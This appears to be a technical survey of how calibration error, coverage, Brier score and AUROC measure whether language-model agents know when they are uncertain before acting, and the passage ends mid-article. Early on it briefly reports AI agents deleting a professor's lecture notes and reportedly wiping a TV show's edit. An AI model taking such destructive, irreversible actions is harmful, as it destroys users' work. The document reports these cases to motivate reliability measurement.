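# Calibration error and coverage as measures of whether language-model agents know when they are uncertain about actions

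## What it means for an agent to know that it is uncertain about an action

Calibration error and coverage are two statistical measures of how well a predictor's stated uncertainty matches its mistakes. Both come from the general study of prediction, and researchers now apply them to language-model agents, in which a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) chooses actions instead of only writing replies. Calibration error compares an agent's confidence in its actions with how often they are right. When an agent keeps a set of plausible actions, coverage measures how often that set contains a right one. Both measures are useful for deciding when an agent should act alone and when it should consult a person first.

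For measurement, an agent knows that it is uncertain about an action when the confidence figures or prediction sets it produces before acting agree with how its actions turn out. This definition applies whether or not the model has inner doubts.

### An agent and its actions

An agent works in a loop. In each turn, the model picks an action based on its goal and what has happened so far, the action queries or changes something outside the model, and the model uses the resulting observation to choose its next action (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Multimodal Embodied Agents*). For the example flight-booking agent in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026), an action can be a database search, a call to a booking function or a question to the customer, and an observation can be a search result or the customer's reply. The whole sequence of actions and observations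 in one task is called a run, or in some papers a trajectory or episode.

Suppose a user asks an AI office assistant to "cancel my meeting with Sam". The assistant searches the calendar and finds two: a budget review on Tuesday with Sam and three other people, and a one-to-one with Sam on Thursday. At this step, it can choose among four candidate actions: cancel Tuesday's meeting, cancel Thursday's, cancel both, or cancel neither. The right action is the one that fits what the user meant. In a test, it is whatever the labels count as correct, and some steps have several right actions.

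If a chatbot gives the wrong day for the meeting with Sam, the user can notice the mistake and ask again. But when an assistant cancels the wrong meeting, notices go to everyone invited before the user has read anything. The assistant can restore the calendar entry, but it cannot unsend the notices, and by then somebody may have filled the slot. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports research by Anthropic in which most agent actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences. Its example of an irreversible action is sending a message to an outside recipient, which the assistant does if anyone on Tuesday's list works elsewhere.

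Even rare failures matter, because a few do far more damage than the rest. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and some are catastrophic. The task may give little warning of which kind will occur. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that Claude deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes at the University of Chicago during a routine office job. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware also reported, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, that an agent with access to a production server had reportedly wiped a finished season, and months of work with it.

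A wrong action can also cause later errors. Suppose the assistant cancels Tuesday's meeting with Sam when the user meant Thursday's. The calendar now shows only one meeting with Sam, which hides the ambiguity. If the user then writes "and move the other one to Friday", the assistant will move the remaining meeting without any sign of uncertainty, and both meetings will be wrong. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues for estimating uncertainty at each step partly because a small early error, such as misreading an ambiguous request, can spread through the run and lead to a confidently wrong outcome.

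### A number, a set, and four things to do

An agent's confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how likely its action is to be right. Suppose an agent assigns 0.62 to cancelling Tuesday's meeting, 0.30 to cancelling Thursday's, 0.05 to cancelling both and 0.03 to cancelling neither. Its best guess is Tuesday, with confidence 0.62. That figure implies a 0.38 risk of error, but it doesn't show whether the 0.38 belongs to one likely alternative or is divided among many unlikely ones.

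A prediction set contains the candidate actions that the agent cannot rule out at a chosen error level, such as one miss in ten. Here it would plausibly contain two actions, cancelling Tuesday's meeting and cancelling Thursday's. The set doesn't show that Tuesday is twice as likely, but the agent can use it to ask the user which of the two meetings to cancel.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot planner built on this idea. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. The language model writes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option for anything not on the list, and the model scores all five. The planner then uses conformal prediction to decide which options to keep. This method uses labelled past cases to choose prediction sets with guaranteed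 average coverage. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks a person to choose if there is more than one.

The office assistant has four options. It can act, and cancel Tuesday's meeting with 0.62 confidence. It can ask the user whether they mean Tuesday's budget review or Thursday's one-to-one. It can look further by searching the mailbox for a message in which Sam and the user discuss dropping one of the two, which takes a few seconds and disturbs nobody. Or it can defer, handing the decision to a person or a stronger model (some papers call this escalating). Asking differs from deferring in that the agent still makes the choice itself, with better information.

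An agent can err by acting when it should ask or by asking when it should act, and a test has to count both errors. *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) includes a calendar test in which an event needs a date, a start time, a duration and a list of attendees. The correct first move is to create the event if the request supplies all four and to ask if anything is missing. The test counts the turns spent on questions and the events that the agent created too early and had to discard.

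Models have both acted too soon and failed to act when they had enough information. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, includes a task in which the user wants a yoga session at 6 p.m. on six consecutive days and asks the agent to check back if there are conflicts. The models of early 2026 often struggled with such tasks and tended to act on the first interpretation that looked valid. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (October 2026), Li, Lin and colleagues found the opposite error on formal problems in scheduling, allocation, apartment choice and matching. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed on 321 of 4,320 decisions, and in 303 of those cases the information already justified acting. This shows that spotting uncertainty and knowing whether it matters are separate skills. It does not show that newer models ask too much at work, because the problems spell out every admissible preference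 and objective, which office requests rarely do.

### Calibration and coverage

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 60% of the actions to which it gives a confidence of 0.6 should be right. If only 40% are, the agent is overconfident at that level. Calibration error is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that poor calibration hurts users by leading them either to trust the agent too much or to take over decisions that it would have got right.

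Coverage is the share of decisions whose prediction set contains a right action. If the assistant handles 100 ambiguous requests and a right action is in its set on 90 of them, coverage is 90%. The set containing both of Sam's meetings counts as a success whichever one the user meant. An assistant can therefore inflate its coverage to 100% by putting all four candidate actions in every set, which tells the user nothing. For this reason, *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also requires sets to be as small as possible. A coverage figure is nearly useless unless the average set size is reported with it.

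Calibration describes the confidence numbers given to individual actions, while coverage describes sets of actions, and both can be measured only over many decisions. The assistant's 0.62 about Tuesday can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated without many other 0.62s to compare it with. Ren and colleagues stress that the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction holds however inaccurate the model's own confidence is. A badly overconfident model can therefore still yield sets with 90% coverage, though the sets will usually be larger than a better model would need. Ren and colleagues use "calibrated confidence" to mean the requirement that the robot, with human help, succeed at a rate the user has chosen, which depends on coverage rather than on calibration in the sense used here.

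"Coverage" also has a second meaning. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, and coverage is the fraction of cases it answers. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) studies personal assistants that reuse a stored response when a lightweight classifier is confident about what the user wants, and otherwise pass the request to a language model. Its headline figure of 94.0% coverage is the share of requests served from storage. The same paper compares this approach with conformal prediction, where coverage means that the prediction set contains the true class. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also uses the word both ways.

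An agent can score high on one of these quantities and low on the other. The assistant that always keeps all four actions in its prediction set has 100% conformal coverage, but if it asks for help whenever the set holds more than one action, it handles no decisions alone. An assistant that always cancels the first meeting it finds handles every decision alone, but its one-action sets contain a right action only as often as that choice happens to be right. From here on, "coverage" means only the share of decisions whose prediction set contains a right action, and "share handled alone" means the share of decisions on which the agent acts without help.

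### Two kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would remove it, and aleatoric if it lies in the data or the world and no amount of knowledge would remove it. Either kind could explain the assistant's 0.62. If the mailbox holds a note from Sam saying "let's drop Thursday" and the assistant has not read it, the uncertainty is epistemic. If there is no such note and nothing in any file favours one meeting over the other, the uncertainty lies in the request, and a better model with the same files would do no better. Had the user written "cancel whichever one Sam is going to miss", the uncertainty might lie in the world, since Sam may not know yet.

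Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division breaks down once a system can hold a conversation. When the two meetings turn up, the ambiguity is irreducible if the system has only the user's five words to go on, but reducible if the user has another turn and can settle it with a single word. They draw on an older argument from engineering, by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, that the label records which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce, not a fact about the uncertainty itself. They propose a separate category, underspecification, for cases where the user has left out information or has not made the task clear. Such cases are common even in plain questions. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known collection of Google queries are ambiguous in this way.

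In practice, an uncertain agent needs to know whether the missing information is in a file it could open, in the user's head, or not yet available anywhere. A single confidence figure doesn't show which. As Matsnev observes, an agent may report low confidence because the choice is hard or because the request is unclear, and only an unclear request calls for a question to the user. Oh and colleagues describe a harmless reason for low confidence. If an assistant could equally well write to Sam first or delete an entry first, its confidence may split between two right actions, and a low figure for each doesn't indicate how likely a mistake is.

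Uncertainty about a request is harmless when it doesn't affect which action the agent should take. Suppose a user asks an assistant to cancel "everything with Sam this week", and the meetings on Tuesday and Thursday are both with Sam alone. The assistant can cancel both without knowing which one prompted the request. Li and colleagues' criterion is that when one action is acceptable under every admissible reading of a request, the agent should take it.

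### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose two assistants each handle 100 requests like this one, and each picks the right meeting 80 times. The first gives every choice a confidence of 0.80. The second gives 0.95 to 80 of its choices, of which 76 are right, and 0.20 to the other 20, of which 4 are right. Both ask the user whenever their confidence is below 0.50, and the user always answers correctly. The first assistant never asks and makes 20 wrong cancellations, while the second asks 20 times and makes 4. Raising the first assistant's threshold above 0.80 would make it ask all 100 times, because it gives its right and wrong choices the same confidence.

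Both assistants are perfectly calibrated, so calibration error alone doesn't distinguish them. The first lacks discrimination, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, defines as whether confidence scores separate successes from failures. This also makes its prediction sets larger. Suppose the right action is always to cancel one of the two meetings. Unless its scores for lower-ranked actions are informative, the first assistant can only add the other meeting to its sets at random, and it has to widen about 50 of them to catch 10 of its 20 misses and reach 90% coverage. The second can leave 80 sets with a single action and widen only the 20 doubtful ones. If those then include the right meeting, its coverage is 96%.

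Calibration and discrimination do not always improve together in real models. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks: GAIA, which sets general assistant tasks such as web research, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it had worsened in some of the newest models. The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after the task ended, so the ratings describe whole runs in hindsight. An assistant deciding which of two meetings to cancel needs a confidence estimate before it cancels either.

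## Labelling right actions and getting a confidence score

To test an agent's confidence, a tester needs a label for each decision recording whether the action was right, and a confidence score fixed before the action runs. Measuring calibration error requires a score only for the action the agent picked, while measuring coverage requires one for every candidate action.

### Who decides that an action was right

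The easiest way to label an agent's actions is to compare them with a recorded demonstration. Someone does the task once, and a program marks the agent's action right if it matches the recorded one. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) labels tool calls this way, counting a call as correct only if it is identical to the one in the data set. The rule is easy to repeat, but it marks every other good action wrong. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives an example with three possible actions: the demonstrated one, another valid one and an invalid one. If an agent shifts probability from the valid alternative to the invalid action, it gets worse, but its matching score stays the same.

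Human annotators can label actions more accurately, but they cost more. For *OpenCUA* (2025), annotators listed several acceptable actions at each step of a computer task. For *GUI-Shepherd* (2025), which concerns agents that operate phone screens, people marked individual steps as correct or incorrect. A second language model can also act as judge. *Android Coach* (2026) instructs its judge to accept a step that makes progress, clears an obstacle or explores sensibly, and to reject one that contradicts the request or repeats an earlier error. A judge model's mistakes end up in the labels, so it is worth having people label a sample as a check. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) avoids this problem by using coding tasks, where tests can show whether the code works.

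For ambiguous requests, the test's author has to decide beforehand what the user meant, write it down and keep it from the agent, because no program can work out from a calendar which meeting with Sam the user had in mind.

### The next step or the final result

Suppose the assistant cancels Tuesday's meeting by mistake, notices, restores it and cancels Thursday's. The first cancellation was wrong judged by its immediate aim, but the calendar ends up correct, so judging by the final state would count the run as a success with no errors. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a benchmark of website tasks, scores only the final state, so mistakes that the agent corrects don't affect the score. This is reasonable for a form that nobody sees until the agent has finished, but it works poorly for cancellations, which send notices immediately.

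Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that every step should be labelled with the outcome of its run, because long tasks have many valid routes and the correctness of a single step is therefore ill-defined. There is also a practical reason to label by outcome, since only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed had labels for every turn.

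Outcome labels turn the confidence score into the probability that the run will succeed. If one bad action ruins a run of thirty steps, the other twenty-nine get the label "wrong" as well. Outcome labels also let a score discriminate well even if it uses no information about what the agent is doing. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In Hathidara's tests, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.787 on household tasks, 0.855 on text adventures and 0.799 on online shopping.

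A label used to decide whether to ask before an action should describe that action. If step labels are too expensive to collect for every action, a tester can collect them only for actions the agent cannot undo. Outcome labels suit decisions about whether to let a run continue.

### When several actions are right

Two differently worded actions can have the same effect, so a labelling rule has to allow for that. *MAGA* (2026) accepts a click within 0.07 of the screen's shorter side from the reference point. It accepts typed text that matches the reference exactly or has a token F1, a measure of word overlap, above 0.5. *ElderBench* (2026) allows a 50-pixel tolerance for clicks and merges several human demonstrations into one graph of screens, so that it accepts any recorded route to the end of the task.

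Loose text matching is risky for actions. "Cancel Tuesday's meeting" and "cancel Thursday's meeting" share two words out of three, which gives a token F1 of 0.67, enough to pass as the same action. Comparing effects is safer, because whether two calls match then depends on which calendar entry they delete, not on their wording.

The rule for labelling answers right can have a large effect on measured calibration. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, scored the same answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 under two rules. Under exact matching, 43.6% were right. Under a looser rule, which accepted any answer that contained the reference or was contained in it, 81.5% were right. An agent that reported 80% confidence on every answer would look almost perfectly calibrated under the loose rule and 36 points overconfident under the strict one.

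A harder problem arises when several genuinely different actions are right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on a new set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. As the number of correct answers increased from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its confidence, measured by agreement among repeated answers, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Confidence also fell under nearly all the other methods, though the percentage the model stated fell only from 94.8% to 92.3%.

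When a question has several right answers, they split the probability between them, as do the equally good actions that Oh and colleagues describe. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model answers two questions about headache drugs 20 times each and is right 18 times on each. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, it gives acetaminophen 18 times, so agreement is 0.9. Asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, it gives acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times, so acetaminophen scores only 0.3, although it is just as correct. The effect is stronger in larger models because they can produce more of the right answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 0.154 for the 70B model and by 0.056 for the 8B model.

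*GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same split in ten runs of a simulated household task, putting a saltshaker on a cabinet. The agent began five runs by looking around and five by walking straight to a countertop. All ten runs succeeded, but only 44% of pairs of runs started with the same action.

Wang and colleagues propose summing the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of scoring one. On questions with mixed numbers of correct answers, this gave an AUROC of 0.767, slightly better than the 0.753 for plain agreement. For an agent, the sum is safe only if all the actions in it are acceptable. If the assistant assigns a probability of 0.62 to cancelling Tuesday's meeting and 0.30 to cancelling Thursday's, the sum is 0.92, but the user wants only one cancelled and the sum doesn't show which.

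### Token probabilities

A language model writes an action as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. Their product is the probability of the whole string. Suppose the call that cancels Tuesday's meeting has five tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.99, 0.62, 0.98 and 0.99, and the third token picks the meeting. The product is 0.59. Every extra token lowers the product, so long actions get lower scores just for being long. The usual correction is the geometric mean, which here is the fifth root of the product, but it comes to 0.90 and hides the model's uncertainty about which meeting to cancel. Using the lowest token probability, 0.62, as the score avoids both problems.

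*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) compared five such formulas in one of the first agents to use uncertainty to decide when to call a tool. Subramani and colleagues instead leave out the tokens in the fixed format of a tool call, because these add noise. In the example, that leaves the 0.62. In the robot planner of Ren and colleagues, the model chooses from a lettered list, so its whole decision is a single token.

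Using token probabilities as the confidence score requires no extra computation, but it is possible only when the model's token probabilities are available. They also measure how likely the model is to write a particular string, which can differ from how likely the action is to be right. If a model first writes out its reasoning and concludes "so I will cancel Tuesday's meeting", the tokens of the call that follows will all have probabilities near 1, even if the choice was close.

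Training a model for conversation further worsens its calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, before and after this training. Accuracy rose, but calibration error in ordinary chat use averaged 15.8 percentage points higher afterwards. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, it rose from 6 to 42 percentage points.

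Results on agents are weak as well. Oh and colleagues averaged token-based scores over whole customer-service runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66. This is a harder test than scoring a single call, because averaging over a whole run can hide one doubtful token, much as the geometric mean does.

### A stated percentage

Any model can state a percentage when asked. The trouble is that the number depends heavily on how one asks, as Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Action*, found with agents in the game Minecraft. They set 30 tasks, from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond, and tried three models with five ways of asking:

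- a plain request for confidence
- a second session in which the model reviews its own answer
- step-by-step reasoning before the rating
- a written plan before the rating
- several candidate plans, each with a probability.

For GPT-4V, the strongest of the three models, calibration error was 0.27 with the plain request and 0.15 with the written plan. Step-by-step reasoning gave 0.16 and raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.83. The two models tuned for Minecraft also improved, but their best calibration errors were still much worse, at 0.26 and 0.34. Thirty tasks are too few to separate 0.15 from 0.16, though the plain request had the highest error for all three models. Yu and colleagues averaged the confidence given at each step over five attempts and labelled planning by whether the task succeeded. Their figures therefore apply to whole tasks, and it is unclear how reliable the confidence at any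 single step was.

Models also express more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options of an exam question either in the model's previous reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Across the six open models, the stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. On a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", the gap was 27 points. The corresponding gaps for GPT-5.2 were 11 and 22 points.

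A tester can use this result to reduce overconfidence without retraining the assistant. The tester starts a new conversation, puts the request, the calendar and the proposed cancellation into the user's message, and asks for the probability that this cancellation is right, instead of asking the assistant how sure it is of its own choice. Some overconfidence remains. Even when answers were framed as the user's, confidence in the four options added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers asked, although only one option could be right. The experiments covered questions and mathematics problems, not actions, so anyone using this method on an agent should check that it works there.

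A small model's stated percentage may carry almost no information. Hathidara asked Qwen2.5-7B at every step how likely the run was to succeed, and AUROC in the three environments was 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46. Training on recorded runs, with a reward for confidence close to the actual outcome, raised these to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. Part of the improvement came from the step number, but some remained after adjusting for it. Such training requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

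### Agreement among repeated runs

An unsure agent will often choose differently when it faces the same situation again. Han and colleagues turned this into a score by taking the model's main answer, sampling nine more with some randomness, and counting how many differed. To apply this idea to the assistant, one would pause it once it has found both meetings, then request its next action ten times without carrying any of them out. If six of the ten actions cancel Tuesday's meeting, the confidence in that action is 0.6.

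The largest study of agreement repeats whole runs. In work presented at a workshop of the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, for a total of 8,000 runs. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a text or give a final answer. When a model's ten runs on a question followed at most two distinct sequences of actions, accuracy was 82–87%, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, it was 41–65%.

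| Model | Accuracy with at most two sequences | Accuracy with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Difficulty explains some of this gap, since hard questions produce both more inconsistent runs and more mistakes. When Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy held for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already consistent and correct on about two thirds of the questions. Checking for agreement also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of questions produced consistent runs and a wrong answer, and these made up 61% of Claude's errors. Even so, three of the models reached 87–88% accuracy by answering only when three runs agreed, while still handling 54–62% of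 the questions alone. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one percentage point.

A confidence score based on agreement between runs depends on how agreement is defined. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through code, Ma and colleagues found that counting distinct action sequences was close to guessing, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.53. One harmless extra action makes two runs count as different. When they instead compared actions only where runs had reached the same state, the AUROC averaged 0.811 across three benchmarks and three models. Requiring the arguments to match as well as the action's name helped in the household tasks, where "go to" is ambiguous without a destination. On AppWorld it made scores slightly worse, because its many function names were already specific.

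Repeated runs are expensive, and they need an environment that can be reset. To test ten times whether an agent cancels the right meeting, for example, the tester needs a copy of the calendar. Sampling only the next action avoids this, but a few samples give only a rough estimate. Under the worst-case bound that Mehta uses, the share measured from ten samples can differ from the true share by as much as 0.43 at 95% confidence, and the share from twenty samples by as much as 0.30. The tester also needs to check that the temperature setting, which controls randomness, takes effect. Gemini 3 Pro at first gave identical sequences in more than 99% of runs because its service did not fully apply the setting, and a tester who missed this would have recorded near-perfect agreement.

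### A small model trained on internal activations

While a language model writes an action, each of its layers computes lists of numbers called activations. A much smaller model, often called a probe, can learn to predict from these whether the action is right. Subramani and colleagues read off the text that each layer would produce if it were the last, and measure how similar it is to the final tool call. They reason that a call is more likely to be right if it forms gradually over the later layers than if it changes at the last moment. A classifier trained on 1,500 labelled calls combines these similarities with the token probability and scores the call before it runs.

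Mammen and colleagues took the last layer's activations at the end of each action, averaged them over the whole run, compressed the result to 64 numbers and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the run succeeded. They tested three open models on command-line, database and Python tasks. The regression's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities, and was higher in all nine combinations of model and task. Because this version averages over the actions of a finished run, it can't be used to stop any of them.

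A probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled cases. It may also have learned only which tasks are hard, and nothing about the particular action. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent tried ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate scores an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty runs, but exactly 0.50 within either task. When the researchers compared runs of the same task by the same model, predictors applied early in the run, including probes, scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Mammen and colleagues recorded one run per task for each model, so their results cannot show how much of the probe's success comes from recognising hard tasks. Knowing that a task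 is hard is useful when deciding whether to start it. To find out whether a probe also helps in deciding whether to stop before a particular cancellation, the tester should compare attempts at the same task.

### When token probabilities are unavailable

Many commercial models provide neither token probabilities nor activations, so only the stated percentage and agreement can be used. The evidence conflicts on which is better. In Mehta's comparison, which used 100 questions and three models, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 and the stated percentage had one of 0.48 to 0.55. Combining them did not help. Ma and colleagues tested newer models on a wider range of tasks and found that stated confidence scored 0.769 on average, higher than every earlier agreement measure they tried (0.729 at best) and lower only than their own measure. Both studies collected the stated confidence after the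 run ended, so neither shows which works better before an action.

An agent can reasonably state a percentage confidence at every step, since this takes only one short extra call. The prompt should present the proposed action as the user's and ask for some reasoning before the number. Sampling the next action ten or twenty times takes more compute, but is worthwhile before actions that are hard to undo. The samples should be grouped by effect, not by wording. A tester should then run both scores on a few hundred labelled decisions of the kind the agent will face, and keep whichever better separates right actions from wrong ones. If neither separates them, no threshold will help, and the agent should ask before every action that it cannot undo.

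## Calculating calibration error for chosen actions

A tester can compute an agent's calibration error in a few lines of code, given a confidence score and a label for every decision. The tester also needs the Brier score and AUROC, because two agents with the same calibration error can differ in how well their confidence scores separate right actions from wrong ones.

### Expected calibration error and the signed gap

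The full name of calibration error is expected calibration error (ECE). Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give its exact form, in which c is the confidence of an action:

ECE = E[ |P(right | c) − c| ]

P(right | c) is the share of right actions among all those to which the agent would ever give confidence c, and E is the average over the confidences it produces. No test can measure P(right | c) directly, since an agent may use the figure 0.87 only once. Testers get round this by sorting the actions into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and treating each bin as one confidence level. If w is the share of all actions that fall in a bin, c their mean confidence and a the share of them that are right, then

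ECE = sum over bins of w × |c − a|

Suppose the office assistant takes 20 actions in a test. It gives ten of them a confidence of 0.9, and seven of those are right. It gives the other ten a confidence of 0.6, and six of those are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the 0.9 bin and zero in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half the actions, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The signed gap is c − a, without the absolute value. It is positive when the agent is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. Over all 20 actions, the assistant's mean confidence is 0.75 and its accuracy is 0.65, so the signed gap is +0.10.

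When a tester pools different kinds of decision, overconfidence on one kind can cancel underconfidence on another. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, found this with Laya, a small model that picks one option from a list. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on questions with three to five. ECE was 0.073 over all 1,065 questions, but 0.143 when they computed it for each type of question and averaged the results. A tester would therefore compute the assistant's ECE separately for cancellations, replies and searches, as long as each group is large enough.

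### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At confidence 0.9, a right action adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right action adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The assistant's total is 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 4.90, which over 20 actions gives a score of 0.245. The calculation needs no bins, and an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate of the probability that the action is right.

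The score mixes calibration with the ability to tell right actions from wrong ones, but some algebra separates them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the steps. In a group of actions that all have confidence c and of which a share a are right, the mean squared error is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

Averaging over the groups, and writing r for the share of all actions that are right, turns this into

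Brier = sum of w(c − a)² − sum of w(a − r)² + r(1 − r)

The first sum, reliability, measures error despite its name, and is zero for a calibrated agent. The second sum, resolution, is subtracted and grows as the groups differ more in accuracy. The last term depends only on the base rate, r, and therefore on how often the agent is right, whatever confidence it reports. For the assistant, reliability is 0.02, resolution is 0.0025 and the base-rate term is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, so the total is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245.

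*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that a forecast is useful in this sense only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, because otherwise stating the base rate every time would score better. The assistant's forecasts do not meet this condition. The two assistants compared earlier each chose the right meeting 80 times in 100, and both had a reliability term of zero. The one that always reported 0.80 has a Brier score of 0.16, while the one that reported 0.95 or 0.20 has a score of 0.07 because its forecasts have higher resolution.

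The split of the Brier score is exact when every action in a group has the same confidence. If a tester puts actions with confidences of 0.81 and 0.89 in the same bin, the split is exact only for the score computed after replacing both values with the bin's mean confidence, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes. Testers should always compute the Brier score itself from the original confidences.

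### AUROC, and the agent that always says 0.65

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right action has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It depends only on the order of the scores. The assistant's 13 right and 7 wrong actions make 91 pairs. The right action has higher confidence in 28 pairs, equal confidence in 45, and lower confidence in 18. AUROC is therefore (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.55.

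Now take a second agent that chooses the same 20 actions but reports a confidence of 0.65 every time.

| Agent | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| Always reports 0.65 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |

The second agent has the better ECE and Brier score, but its confidence doesn't indicate which actions to check. If the user has time to review ten of the 20, the first agent can point to the ten at 0.6, which contain four of the seven mistakes. With the second agent, the user has to pick ten at random and will find 3.5 mistakes on average. The difference is small because the first agent's AUROC is only 0.55. Low calibration error shows that an agent's confidence is right on average at each level it uses. Since an agent may use only one level, low calibration error does not show that it knows when it is uncertain.

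Two confidence scores from a real model can both look well calibrated yet differ in how well they separate correct answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared stated and internal confidence in Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images. On clean images, the model was 99% accurate and both scores stayed between 0.8 and 1, so both looked well calibrated. However, AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal confidence. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for agreement among answers and 0.037 for a score from the model's internals, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Agreement still had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, although the question sets behind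 these figures were not identical.

A poorly calibrated estimator can still separate right outputs from wrong ones perfectly. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimator that gives 0.75 to every right output and 0.25 to every wrong one. Its ECE is 0.25, but its AUROC is 1, and acting only on outputs scored above 0.5 would avoid every mistake.

Typical figures for tool calls are well below that. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested eight open models on a benchmark of function calls. The best simple score, the log-probability of the whole call, had an average AUROC of 0.76 over four kinds of task combined. Leaving out tokens that carry no meaning, such as fixed formatting, improved calibration but hardly changed AUROC, so one can change without the other. Ye and colleagues also warn against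 averaging AUROC over separate tasks. AUROC can be lower for the combined tasks than for any single task, because a confidence of 0.7 may be high for one task and low for another. If the assistant will use one threshold for all its tools, the tester should compute AUROC on all of them together.

### Choosing bins and allowing for small samples

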